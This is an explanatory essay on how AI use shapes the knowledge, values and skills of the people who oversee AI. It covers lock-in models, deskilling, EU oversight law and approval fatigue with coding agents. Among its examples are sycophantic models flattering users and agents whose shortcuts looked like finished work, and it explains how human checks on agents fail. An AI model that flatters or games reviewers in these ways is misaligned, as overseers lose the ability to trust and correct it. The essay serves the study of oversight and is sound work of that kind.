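# How AI systems shape the beliefs, education and judgment of the people who oversee them

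## What the loop is and whom it affects

Human oversight of AI means the arrangements by which people monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system. The people who do this also look things up with AI, take its advice, learn subjects from it and increasingly use it to check other AI systems' work. If that use changes what they know, value or can do, it also changes how well they correct the systems. Because developers train new models partly on human text and ratings, the change can carry over into later models. The result is a feedback loop, and researchers disagree about how strong it is and whether it does harm.

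An invented case, set in a real laboratory, illustrates the whole cycle. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in that laboratory, where computational biologists test AI agents (programs that plan and carry out many-step tasks with little supervision) on ordinary lab work. Some of the agents' results looked finished until closer review found a shortcut or misaligned data.

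Suppose a young biologist in such a laboratory learned most of her statistics from a chatbot, including the habit of dropping samples that look like outliers before comparing two groups, without setting a rule beforehand. Choosing which measurements to discard after seeing them can produce a difference that does not exist. She now reviews analyses written by an agent. In one of them, the agent drops four samples, and the difference between the groups becomes statistically significant. She asks a second model to check the analysis, but it was trained on much the same text as the first and finds no problem. The analysis also looks like the statistics she knows, so she approves it. The developer logs the approval and, if its terms allow, uses the analysis as an example of good work in training. The next version of the agent drops outliers a little more readily, and somebody else learns statistics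 from it.

She did what a conscientious reviewer would do, including getting a second opinion. The error still reached the next system because AI output changed her knowledge, she used that knowledge to judge AI, and her judgment shaped that system. The same three links can involve values or skill instead of knowledge. Breaking any link stops the error. It would probably have stopped if she had taken a statistics course or if the developer had never trained on approvals. The links can also pass on improvements. If the chatbot had taught her sound statistics, they would have carried better judgment into the next model.

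Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a version of the loop that can arise from tiredness alone, without any false belief. A tired overseer approves an agent's plan if the explanation reads fluently, where an alert one might scrutinise it and withhold approval. If developers count approvals as successes, training favours confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim, all of which make the next overseer less attentive. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and support it by combining evidence about its separate steps, which is weaker than evidence from following one system through the whole loop.

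Ratings are only one way people's views get back into the models. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) treats AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information. AI produces information when a chatbot explains something, mediates it when a search tool summarizes what other people wrote, and receives it when a model is trained on what people write afterwards.

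### How language models learn from people

A language model starts by learning to predict text. The training program shows it a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word-piece, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct one more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can reproduce the facts, styles and common mistakes of its sources. People wrote most of the early training text. Text that people now write with AI help, or under AI's influence, can also become training text.

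Predicting text does not by itself make a model helpful, so developers add preference training, which moves the model towards outputs that people (or models standing in for people) rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the standard recipe, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* chosen so that

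probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The two scores end up equal if raters split evenly and one point apart if they pick A about 73 times in 100. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

The formula shows why the raters' judgment matters. Suppose two answers are identical except that one contains a subtle error. If raters cannot see the error, they choose at random, the answers score equally, and training does not discourage the error. If they find the faulty answer more pleasing, training pushes the model towards it. The usual example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models endorsed users more often than human judges did, yet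 users preferred and trusted those models more.

A rater's weaknesses matter much less where a program can check the answer, as with a formal proof or code that has to pass tests, because developers can reward correctness directly (although somebody still has to choose the tests). Developers also hand more of the rating to other models. This avoids rater fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues think it further weakens human feedback as a means of correction.

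### Who the overseers are

An overseer, in the broad sense the loop requires, is anyone whose judgment is meant to correct an AI system. Most writing on oversight uses a narrower sense. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation designates and trains particular people, and divides it into layers. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient does real-time oversight. A developer who tracks drift in a system's accuracy over many cases and eventually retrains it does systemic oversight. A hospital compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts.

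That definition excludes voters and most people who click "approve" on their own laptops. Their judgments still influence the systems through the rules that elected governments write and the usage data that developers collect.

| Overseer | What the person judges | How AI use could alter the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| User of an agent | Whether to allow its next action | Constant approval prompts wear down attention |
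| Paid rater | Which of two answers is better | AI answers set the rater's idea of a good answer, or the rater lets a model choose |
| Professional reviewer | Whether an output is fit to use | Practice at doing the task without the aid dries up |
| Researcher | Whether a model or a result is sound | AI helps to design the test as well as to pass it |
| Regulator | Whether a system meets the rules | AI summaries replace the technical file |
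| Voter | Who should govern, and by what policies | AI supplies the information and sometimes the advice |

The entries in the last column are possibilities, and the evidence for them is uneven. For voters, there is at least a figure for exposure. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 11% of the American AI-companion users it surveyed in May 2026 had used their bot to explore who or what to vote for. These users are a much smaller group than all voters, and exploring a choice with a bot does not mean being swayed by it.

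Passi and Singh name four things an overseer of agents needs: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, a view of its actions, control over its behaviour, and the chance to intervene in time. Builders and employers can provide much of the last three through logs, permissions and pause buttons. But overseers must have the knowledge themselves, and the biologist lacked it.

### Deferring, forgetting and never learning

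Her approval failed as a check because it was not independent. Judgment is independent here if its errors do not come from the system under review or from a source that shares the system's errors. It need not be more accurate. Suppose two reviewers each miss one fault in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one fault in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same faults, one in ten still gets past, and the second review only makes people more confident in the result.

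People can fail to correct a system for different reasons. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong and to miss what it fails to flag. A pathologist with this bias may be able to spot a tumour on her own but not look hard enough when the aid reports "clear". Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Someone who trained with the aid from the first day may never have acquired the ability. Mitchell and colleagues worry especially about this case, because a person needs solid knowledge of a field to step in when automation fails.

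Taking the aid away helps to tell these cases apart. Without it, a pathologist who was merely deferring does as well as she ever did, while one who has been deskilled does worse than she used to. A pathologist who never learned the skill has no earlier score, so a before-and-after study will miss the problem, and researchers have to compare her with people who trained differently. The remedies also differ. Making a reviewer record her own view before she sees the machine's may counter deference, but it does little for someone who can't form a view of her own.

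### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal description of these duties. It applies them to "high-risk" systems, which include many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, as well as AI in certain medical devices. In the current text of *Article 14*, the main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts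 on it, unless the law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support those people.

Neither article provides for maintaining that competence. A deployer could argue that a radiologist who was fit for the job in 2028 still qualifies in 2033, even if she has not read a scan unaided since. A court might answer that "necessary competence" is a continuing condition, which seems the more natural reading, but the articles set no interval for retesting and no minimum of unaided practice. Deployers must monitor how the AI system operates, but not how often its overseers catch errors. Neither article restricts where the competence comes from, so the biologist could satisfy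 Article 26 with statistics learned from the system she reviews, and the two people who confirm a biometric match could both rely on the same software.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since a person can know about the bias and still miss an error. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for concentrating on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. Workload, for instance, is a contextual cause that employers largely control.

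These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, and that systems meant for public authorities are treated separately.

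The same regulation relaxed a broader duty. Organisations that provide or deploy AI previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support its development, but the European Union states that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The EU said it made the change because of the compliance burden, particularly on smaller firms.

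### How many people are exposed

Most professional overseers encounter AI at work, where regular users are still a minority. Gallup found that, as of August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI in their jobs daily, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing, while most noticed no change in mental effort. The lack of change in effort is only mildly reassuring, because how hard people feel they are working is a poor guide to whether a skill is fading.

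Young people use AI more widely for learning and advice. Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that 82% had used AI to find information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it for company. In 14 of the countries the survey ran online without random sampling, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Many of these people will be reviewing AI output at work within a few years, and some will have no skills from before AI to fall back on.

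Chatbot use contributes more to the loop if people believe what chatbots tell them. Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026). Between 63% and 70% trusted chatbot information at least somewhat on each of five public topics, including elections, health and the law. Experts, online search, and friends and family still ranked higher for trust on most topics, so these sources could correct false beliefs that people get from chatbots. The participants came from an online research panel, and 93% of them had tried a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study that Enock and Margetts cite, so the general public may trust chatbots less.

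### Three views and five questions

One view is that people and AI models will come to share the same errors and confirm them for each other. This would end in lock-in, a state in which a belief is dominant and held so confidently that new evidence no longer changes it. Some researchers have built formal models of how a population could reach that state. Expertise offers limited protection, because an expert who shares an error will approve output that contains it.

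Another view is that the danger lies in overseers losing their skills. It comes from the "ironies of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, when she argued that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. On this view, overseers' beliefs might stay sound for years, and the harm would appear only when a system went wrong and nobody could tell.

The third view is that human judgment will adapt or improve. People learned how far to trust search engines, and they may learn the same about AI. AI may also teach them more than they forget and help them catch errors they would have missed alone.

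These views differ on five factual questions. The first is whether relying on AI weakens what people can do without it. The fear of lost ability depends heavily on the answer. The second is whether ordinary use changes people's beliefs and values, and whether the change lasts. The third is whether people are coming to think alike, and how much less effective that makes a group of checkers. The fourth is whether judgments that AI has shaped return to the models in any quantity, or whether other sources of training outweigh them. If they don't return, oversight may still get worse, but there is no loop. The fifth is whether independent checking can be preserved at a cost that the organisations deploying AI will bear.

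## The view that people and models lock in shared errors

The biologist who dropped outliers passed one mistake on to one model. People who fear lock-in ask what happens when millions of users repeat the same loop for years. Nearly everyone thinks the Earth orbits the Sun, but that agreement is not lock-in, because good enough observations could still change astronomers' minds. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to values as well as facts. It gives geocentrism as an example of a false belief that could dominate, and support for slavery as an example of a harmful belief that no measurement could refute.

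Economists already used "lock-in" for a technology or habit that people would lose too much by giving up. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) extends that idea to AI, arguing that once enough people delegate, they would lose so much by stopping that they continue even as the benefits shrink. Somebody stuck in that way may know that the AI is often wrong. Locked-in belief is worse for oversight, because the overseer sees nothing to correct.

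### How the same evidence gets counted again and again

Qiu and colleagues express this fear in a small mathematical model. In it, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. At every step, the AI and each person take a new measurement with some random error. The errors are independent and average zero, so anyone who averaged only their own measurements would eventually approach the true number.

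Each participant holds two estimates. The private one is the average of her own measurements. The combined one, which Qiu and colleagues call the aggregate belief, also includes what she hears, and it is the only one she shares. Each estimate has a precision, a measure of how sure she is of it. Ten equally good measurements give ten times the precision of one. By Bayes' theorem, the correct way to merge two independent sources is to add their precisions and average their estimates, weighting each by its precision.

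Two trust weights control the merging. The AI counts a fraction λ₁ of the precision that each person reports, and each person counts a fraction λ₂ of the precision that the AI reports. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, 0 means ignoring it, and 0.2 means treating the AI as if it had a fifth of the evidence it claims. The people never talk to one another. At each step, then,

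person's combined precision = precision of her own measurements + λ₂ × AI's last combined precision

AI's combined precision = precision of its own measurements + λ₁ × sum of the people's last combined precisions.

Adding precisions is correct only if the sources are independent, and here they aren't. Suppose Ana measures 12 and reports it. The AI includes her 12 in its estimate and broadcasts the result. Ana treats the broadcast as separate evidence and becomes more confident, although it partly reflects her own measurement. She reports her new confidence, and the AI counts the 12 again. The same happens with everyone else's measurements, and nobody subtracts their own contribution. Qiu and colleagues think this resembles real practice, because developers treat human ratings as if the model had not influenced the raters, and users treat a chatbot as an independent source.

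To find out when this runs away, follow one unit of precision held by the AI. Each of the N − 1 people adds λ₂ units to her own total. Each then reports back, and the AI adds λ₁ of what each reports. After one round trip the unit has come back as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If that product is below 1, the echo dies out. If it is above 1, the echo grows by the same factor on every trip, while new measurements only add a fixed amount at each step. Geometric growth always overtakes linear growth in the end, so lock-in occurs when

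(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 101 participants, N − 1 is 100. If both weights are 0.05, the product is 0.25. A unit of evidence comes back as a quarter, then a sixteenth, and in total counts for about one and a third, so the group is slightly overconfident but still reaches the truth. If both weights are 0.2, the product is 4, and the group locks in even though people discount the AI's confidence by 80%. The unit comes back as 4, then 16, then 64, and exceeds a million after ten round trips, by which time each person has taken only about twenty new measurements.

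In the theorem as printed, the private estimate locks in, but that must be a mistake. A private estimate is an average of independent, unbiased measurements, so it converges on the truth whatever anyone else believes. The proof in the paper's appendix tracks the error of the combined estimate, which locks in at a value that mostly reflects the first few rounds.

In this idealised case, that value is hardly wrong at all. With 101 participants and weights of 0.2, the equations give a final estimate that typically misses by less than a tenth of the error in one person's single measurement, because a hundred independent people make a good first guess and the loop keeps the group there. The model demonstrates runaway confidence, but a large error needs something extra, such as early evidence that misleads everyone in the same direction. That is plausible if they all learned from the same flawed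 source. The loop makes such a bad start permanent, whereas better evidence would otherwise gradually correct it. The exception is a person who keeps a separate record of her own measurements. Within about 200 measurements, her private average would be closer to the truth than the group's confident answer.

### People who discount AI, and evidence that doesn't come from people

A group can lock in a shared error even when most of its members are sceptical of the AI. Qiu and colleagues extend the result to people with different weights that change slowly over time. For each person, they multiply the weight the AI gives that person by the weight the person gives the AI, then compare the sum of these products with the threshold. Suppose the AI gives each person a weight of 0.2, ten people trust it at 0.5 and ninety trust it at only 0.01. The sum is 0.2 × (5 + 0.9) = 1.18, which is over the threshold.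 The ninety sceptics end up with the same error as the other ten, because the AI's stated confidence grows without limit and even 1% of it eventually outweighs their own measurements. They would escape if they ignored the AI completely or, as some real people surely do, discounted it more heavily the surer it sounded.

Group size is a weaker point in the argument. A larger N makes the threshold easier to cross, but Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users wouldn't necessarily cause lock-in when trust is low, because people give each voice less weight as a group grows. A poll of five million may move a reader less than a talk with five friends. If training averages people's opinions without adding up their confidence, the AI's weight on each person is about 1/(N − 1), so N cancels out and lock-in requires λ₂ to exceed 1. People would then have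 to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Many do in fields they know nothing about, but a competent reviewer in her own field has less reason to. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether training on more people's agreement makes a model more confident, which can't be determined from the mathematics.

The threshold does not depend on measurement quality, so better instruments improve the initial estimate but do not weaken the feedback between people and models. Proof checkers, software tests and laboratory experiments can weaken it, because training on their results lowers λ₁, in mathematics almost to zero. Qiu and colleagues accept that these sources and human fact-checking counteract lock-in, and they leave open which effect is stronger. Their argument is strongest for judgments that have no external check, such as whether a risk is acceptable or a summary is fair, and overseers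 have to make many of those.

A similar problem can arise with a single user and no retraining. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a person who reasons perfectly by Bayes' theorem and tells a chatbot her hypothesis. The chatbot replies with examples that fit the hypothesis, and she treats them as data that an honest source drew from the world. The paper proves that a population of such people gets no nearer the truth, while each of them grows steadily more certain of her original hypothesis. Better reasoning would not help them, because their mistake is about where the examples came from.

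### A simulation with a hundred language models

Qiu and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with opinions in ordinary language by having 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play members of the public. They took the starting opinions from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The four topics included whether population decline is good for the young and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring. In each round, every simulated person consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that had seen the group's opinions, and then stated an updated view. A larger model placed each view on a scale from 0 to 1.

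Opinions on all four topics converged near the ends of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, the group began split into two camps, with an overall average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds had clustered tightly around 0.9. The pattern held across eight runs.

The instructions explain part of this convergence. They told the simulated people that the authority had expertise, limited them to fewer than ten words, and forbade them to call the issue complex. They told the authority to pick one of the existing opinions. The simulation also introduced no new evidence. Any group whose members keep copying from a shared pool will lose variety by chance, even without an AI, so convergence alone is weak evidence for the double-counting mechanism. None of the four questions has a correct answer, so the runs can't show a group settling on a falsehood. They do show that the loop can operate when participants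 exchange plain sentences rather than numerical precisions.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence, which they call preliminary, includes real chat logs in which the variety of users' ideas fell after some model updates. They also cite laboratory experiments by Glickman and Sharot in which bias grew as people and AI interacted.

### Why fast retraining is fragile

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) raises a related worry using the DeGroot model, a standard tool for studying how opinions spread. In this model, each person's next belief is a weighted average of the beliefs of the people she listens to, rather than the result of applying Bayes' theorem. Everyone makes one noisy observation, at the start only. If the network connects everybody, beliefs converge on a consensus.

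Acemoglu and colleagues then add an AI aggregator. At each step it forms a weighted average *m* of everyone's current beliefs, with the weights standing for how much each group contributes to the training data. Its output *a* moves part of the way towards that average:

a(t + 1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t).

A low ρ means fast retraining, since little of the old output survives. Each person *i* then mixes the AI's output into what she hears from others:

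new belief = (1 − β_i) × average of the people she listens to + β_i × a(t),

where β_i is how much she relies on the AI.

The group's best possible estimate is an equal average of all the original observations. The learning gap is the distance between that average and the consensus the group reaches. A gap exists even without AI, because well-connected people have too much influence. Acemoglu and colleagues study a majority and a minority who each talk mostly among themselves. Members of the majority have more links, so their observations get more weight than they would in an equal average.

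If a society's links and habits are known exactly, there is always a range of training weights that shrinks the gap. No developer knows these things exactly, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for weights that help across a whole range of segregation and for every pattern of reliance on the AI. They prove that such weights exist when retraining is slower than a threshold speed, and that essentially none exist when it is faster. Their proof puts the threshold at ρ of one half or more, so no weights work reliably if each update replaces over half of the previous output.

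An example makes the reason clearer. Let the majority be twice the size of the minority, let people be fifty times likelier to have a link to someone in their own group than to someone in the other, and let the training weights match the population exactly, two-thirds to one-third. One group relies heavily on the AI (β = 0.9) and the other barely uses it (β = 0.05). The formula that Acemoglu and colleagues derive for the consensus gives the majority these shares of influence, where the ideal is 67%:

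| | Minority relies on the AI | Majority relies on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 80% |
| Fast retraining (ρ = 0.1) | 93% | 30% |
| Slow retraining (ρ = 0.99) | 70% | 65% |

The training data are perfectly representative throughout. Under fast retraining, whichever group relies on the AI repeats its output instead of passing on what the group observed, so the other group's observations dominate. Weighting the data to correct for one group's reliance would make the results worse when the other group is the one relying on the AI. Slow retraining avoids the problem because the output stays close to the AI's first average, which reflects the independent opinions people held before the AI had influenced anyone.

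Segregation this extreme exaggerates the effect. If people are only five times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone outside it, fast retraining gives the majority 80% when the minority relies on the AI, barely worse than the 76% it would have had with no AI. The theorem requires a range that includes very divided societies, although Acemoglu and colleagues say that this condition simplifies the proof and isn't strictly necessary. Retraining speed is measured in steps, and one step is one round of people revising their beliefs. A model that developers retrain twice a year may therefore count as slow, while one that searches this morning's posts may count as fast.

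### Several local aggregators against one global one

Acemoglu and colleagues also ask whether one AI should summarise everything. Suppose a coastal community knows about fishing and a valley community knows about farming. A local AI aggregator for fishing learns only from the coast, one for farming learns only from the valley, and each community relies on its own aggregator more than the other community does. Under these assumptions, the local aggregators bring the consensus on both topics closer to the truth than it would be without any aggregator, however quickly they are retrained.

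If a single global aggregator, which uses the same source weights for every topic, replaces the local aggregators, learning gets worse on at least one topic. Suppose the coast ends up with 60% of the influence on everything. Then people who know nothing about fishing have 40% of the influence on it, and people who know nothing about farming have 60% of the influence on that. These two shares always add up to 100%, however influence is split. With local aggregators, the corresponding shares add up to less, so the global aggregator can't match them on both topics.

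The result applies less to large AI companies than it first appears to, because a big language model can draw mainly on fishermen when the question is about fish, and it then behaves like a collection of local aggregators. The mathematics also assigns uninformed people a starting belief of zero, which counts as an opinion, whereas real people can say they don't know. Still, the advice suits the biologist, because a second model trained on text that statisticians had vetted would have been more likely to catch her error than one trained on roughly the same text as the first.

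### A world that keeps changing

Slow retraining looks free in this model only because nothing new ever happens. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, researchers at Google DeepMind, study the opposite situation, where circumstances change and people's values need to change with them. Each person has an assistant that keeps a model of her values and updates it at rate λ (a different quantity from the trust weights above). The assistant pulls her towards that model with strength α, while experience pulls her towards the values that suit current conditions with strength *w*. If conditions drift at a steady speed *v*, and random variation and differences between neighbours play no part, she ends up trailing them by

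(v / w) × (1 + α / λ).

With α at 0.2, an assistant that updates slowly (λ = 0.05) leaves her five times as far behind as she would be on her own, while one that updates quickly (λ = 0.5) leaves her 1.4 times as far behind. Slow updating protected the group in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, but here it puts her further behind. The two results are compatible because retaining old opinions helps while the observations behind them are still good and does harm once those observations are out of date.

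Tomašev and colleagues also describe "trust traps". In their model, people use an assistant as long as it agrees with them, whether or not either is right about the world. A user will therefore keep using an assistant if both go out of date together. The researchers conclude that alignment of fixed strength can lock in old values and that assistants should adapt.

All this assumes that people are still gathering new information. The evidence that this matters comes from an experiment. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) describes training successive generations of a small language model on facts about 2,000 fictional people and the cities they lived in. In each generation, 30% of the text stated the current facts and the previous model wrote the rest. When nobody moved, models that carried their learning forward reached 65% accuracy, compared with 55% for models trained only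 on fresh text. When 40% of the people moved between generations, the models that carried their learning forward fell to 28% accuracy, and for 21% of people they named a city where the person used to live. Models trained only on fresh text stayed near 53% and gave outdated answers for at most 3% of people.

Fresh text comes from people, who can save effort by asking the model. Le works out what happens if finding a fact out takes effort equal to 0.3 of the value of a correct answer and asking takes none. People switch to asking, copied answers fill the next model's training data, and its accuracy falls to 70%, the point at which asking is no better than finding out. On average people end up no better off than before the model existed, though if some find learning harder than others do, those people gain. Economists call the extreme case, in which shared knowledge runs down because too few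 people add to it, knowledge collapse. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that archives and filters can't solve this, because they keep one set of training data clean but can't restore the independence of the people who write the next.

In Le's model, people can escape lock-in by checking answers. If they can test an answer against the world at a cost of 0.05 and research it themselves only when it fails, accuracy settles at about 93%. It stays there because the person who checks benefits from doing so. This works only if checking costs less than 0.21. Le tested neither result on real users, but the results still give those who fear lock-in something specific to watch, which is the cost of checking an answer against something other than another model.

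### Culture and institutions

The broadest version of the fear concerns whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work and thought. Ideas have needed people to hold and spread them, so ideas that ruined those people tended to die out. That limit weakens if AI systems write, select and pass on ideas. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered later training data. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in an unrelated company's model. States have had a limit too, since they needed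 taxpayers, workers and soldiers and so had reason to educate them and give them rights. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because economic power brings influence over culture and law. On this account, overseers could keep sound beliefs and still lose the power to act on them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in this view all pushes in the same direction. He argues that technologies have always provoked organised resistance, reinterpretation and conflict, and that a forecast without these describes a society that moves towards disaster with no serious opposition. This is a fair criticism of a scenario that its proponents call effectively irreversible. It applies more strongly to jobs and political power than to belief, though, because resistance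 usually starts with a grievance that people can see, such as losing a job to a machine, and someone who shares an error with her colleagues, her textbooks and every model she consults has no such grievance.

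## The view that overseers lose the ability to check

Some people worry more about lost skill than about shared error, and their argument needs fewer assumptions. Checking takes skill, skill takes practice, and automation removes the practice, so oversight can get worse even if no one believes anything false.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The argument is much older than chatbots. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to the people who run industrial plants and fly aircraft once computers do most of the work. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operators the rest. In practice, the operators watch the machine and take over when it fails.

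Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may handle the process like a novice again. He may overshoot and make the output swing around its target, when he could once have moved it to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. He takes over only when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. He also struggles to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

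Knowledge also fades, since people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and Bainbridge doubted that they would retain much from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Most of the people who now review AI-written code learned to program before AI could do it, so the same concern applies to code review.

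Even a well-practised operator needs to know what is happening when he takes over. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have time to do that.

Monitoring the system is also hard, because experiments have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

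Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Employers are likely to do the opposite and train people less when a machine rarely fails. Her paper describes this mechanism but doesn't estimate how large the effect is.

### Overseeing agents

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent gives its overseer far more to follow than a control panel did: its plan, its written reasoning, the tools it uses, the data it passes to them, and its exchanges with other agents. All this appears faster than anyone can read it. The overseer is often also the user, who has to interrupt her own work every few minutes to approve something.

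People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts usually work, so people have little reason to drop them. Overseers gradually lose track of what the agent is doing, and then can't step in effectively even if they notice a problem.

The best figures on approval fatigue come from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with 1,053 paid professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about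 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making a case for replacing human approval. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent put to them, which suggests that people still think when a question seems worth the effort. More importantly, the fall from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, which are too short for people to forget what a dangerous command looks like. The test measured attention and can't show whether skill fades over months.

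Anthropic responded by making an automated check the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. In the same test, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers caught 13.6%. The testers were a poor backstop for the check, catching only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, or about 5%. If the check blocks the agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. As in the emergency takeover Bainbridge described, she then has to judge commands of a kind she has stopped reading, at a point when the agent keeps attempting things that look risky.

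Mitchell and colleagues argue that lost attention leads to lost skill because people who hand over the work have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations and build up knowledge. They mention both newcomers, who may never acquire the skill, and experts who rely too heavily on AI slightly outside their own field, such as an experienced programmer using an agent to work in an unfamiliar language. Much of their support for a lasting decline comes from self-reports and research on other kinds of automation. Their slogan also goes a little too far, since a reviewer who works through an analysis line by line is practising and may even learn from it. The decline they describe begins when reviewers approve the work without examining it.

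Mitchell and colleagues argue that clearer explanations and fuller logs help but are not the complete fix some people expect, because a reader needs judgment to use an explanation, explanations can be wrong, and a plausible one can lead her to settle on an opinion too early. Bainbridge pointed out that people remember information better if they have had to think about it, so an operator may learn very little about the plant from a display that is effortless to read. A fluent AI summary could have the same drawback.

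### Why a better checker can leave weaker people behind it

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows how even a careful employer, who might hope to manage tiredness and neglect, can end up with weak overseers. The paper is about verification capacity, the ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated checker. In its main example, managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every error that gets through, so neither complacency nor pushing costs onto others can explain the result.

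In their model, evidence about whether a piece of work contains an error comes from basic checks that anyone could do, from the reviewers' skill, and from the automated checker. The amounts add up to a total *E*, and

probability of catching an error = Φ(√E − 1.645).

Φ converts a distance on the normal (bell-shaped) curve into a probability. The number 1.645 comes from allowing reviewers to flag only 5% of sound work. Without this limit on false alarms, they could catch every error by rejecting everything.

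Basic checks are worth 0.25 units of evidence. Suppose the reviewers have 2 units of skill and could acquire a third. With no checker, the third unit raises detection from 44% to 56%. With a weak checker worth 2.25 units, it raises detection from 68% to 76%. With a strong checker worth 16 units, detection is already 99.6%, and the third unit adds only about 0.1 percentage points. The unit costs the same in every case, so an employer who buys skill until it stops paying for itself will buy less when the checker is strong. Skill would still be valuable if the checker failed, but in this example a working checker has only a 3% chance of failing in the next period.

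Gan and Gan work out what three employers would do over a long spell in which the checker keeps working, and then switch the checker off:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

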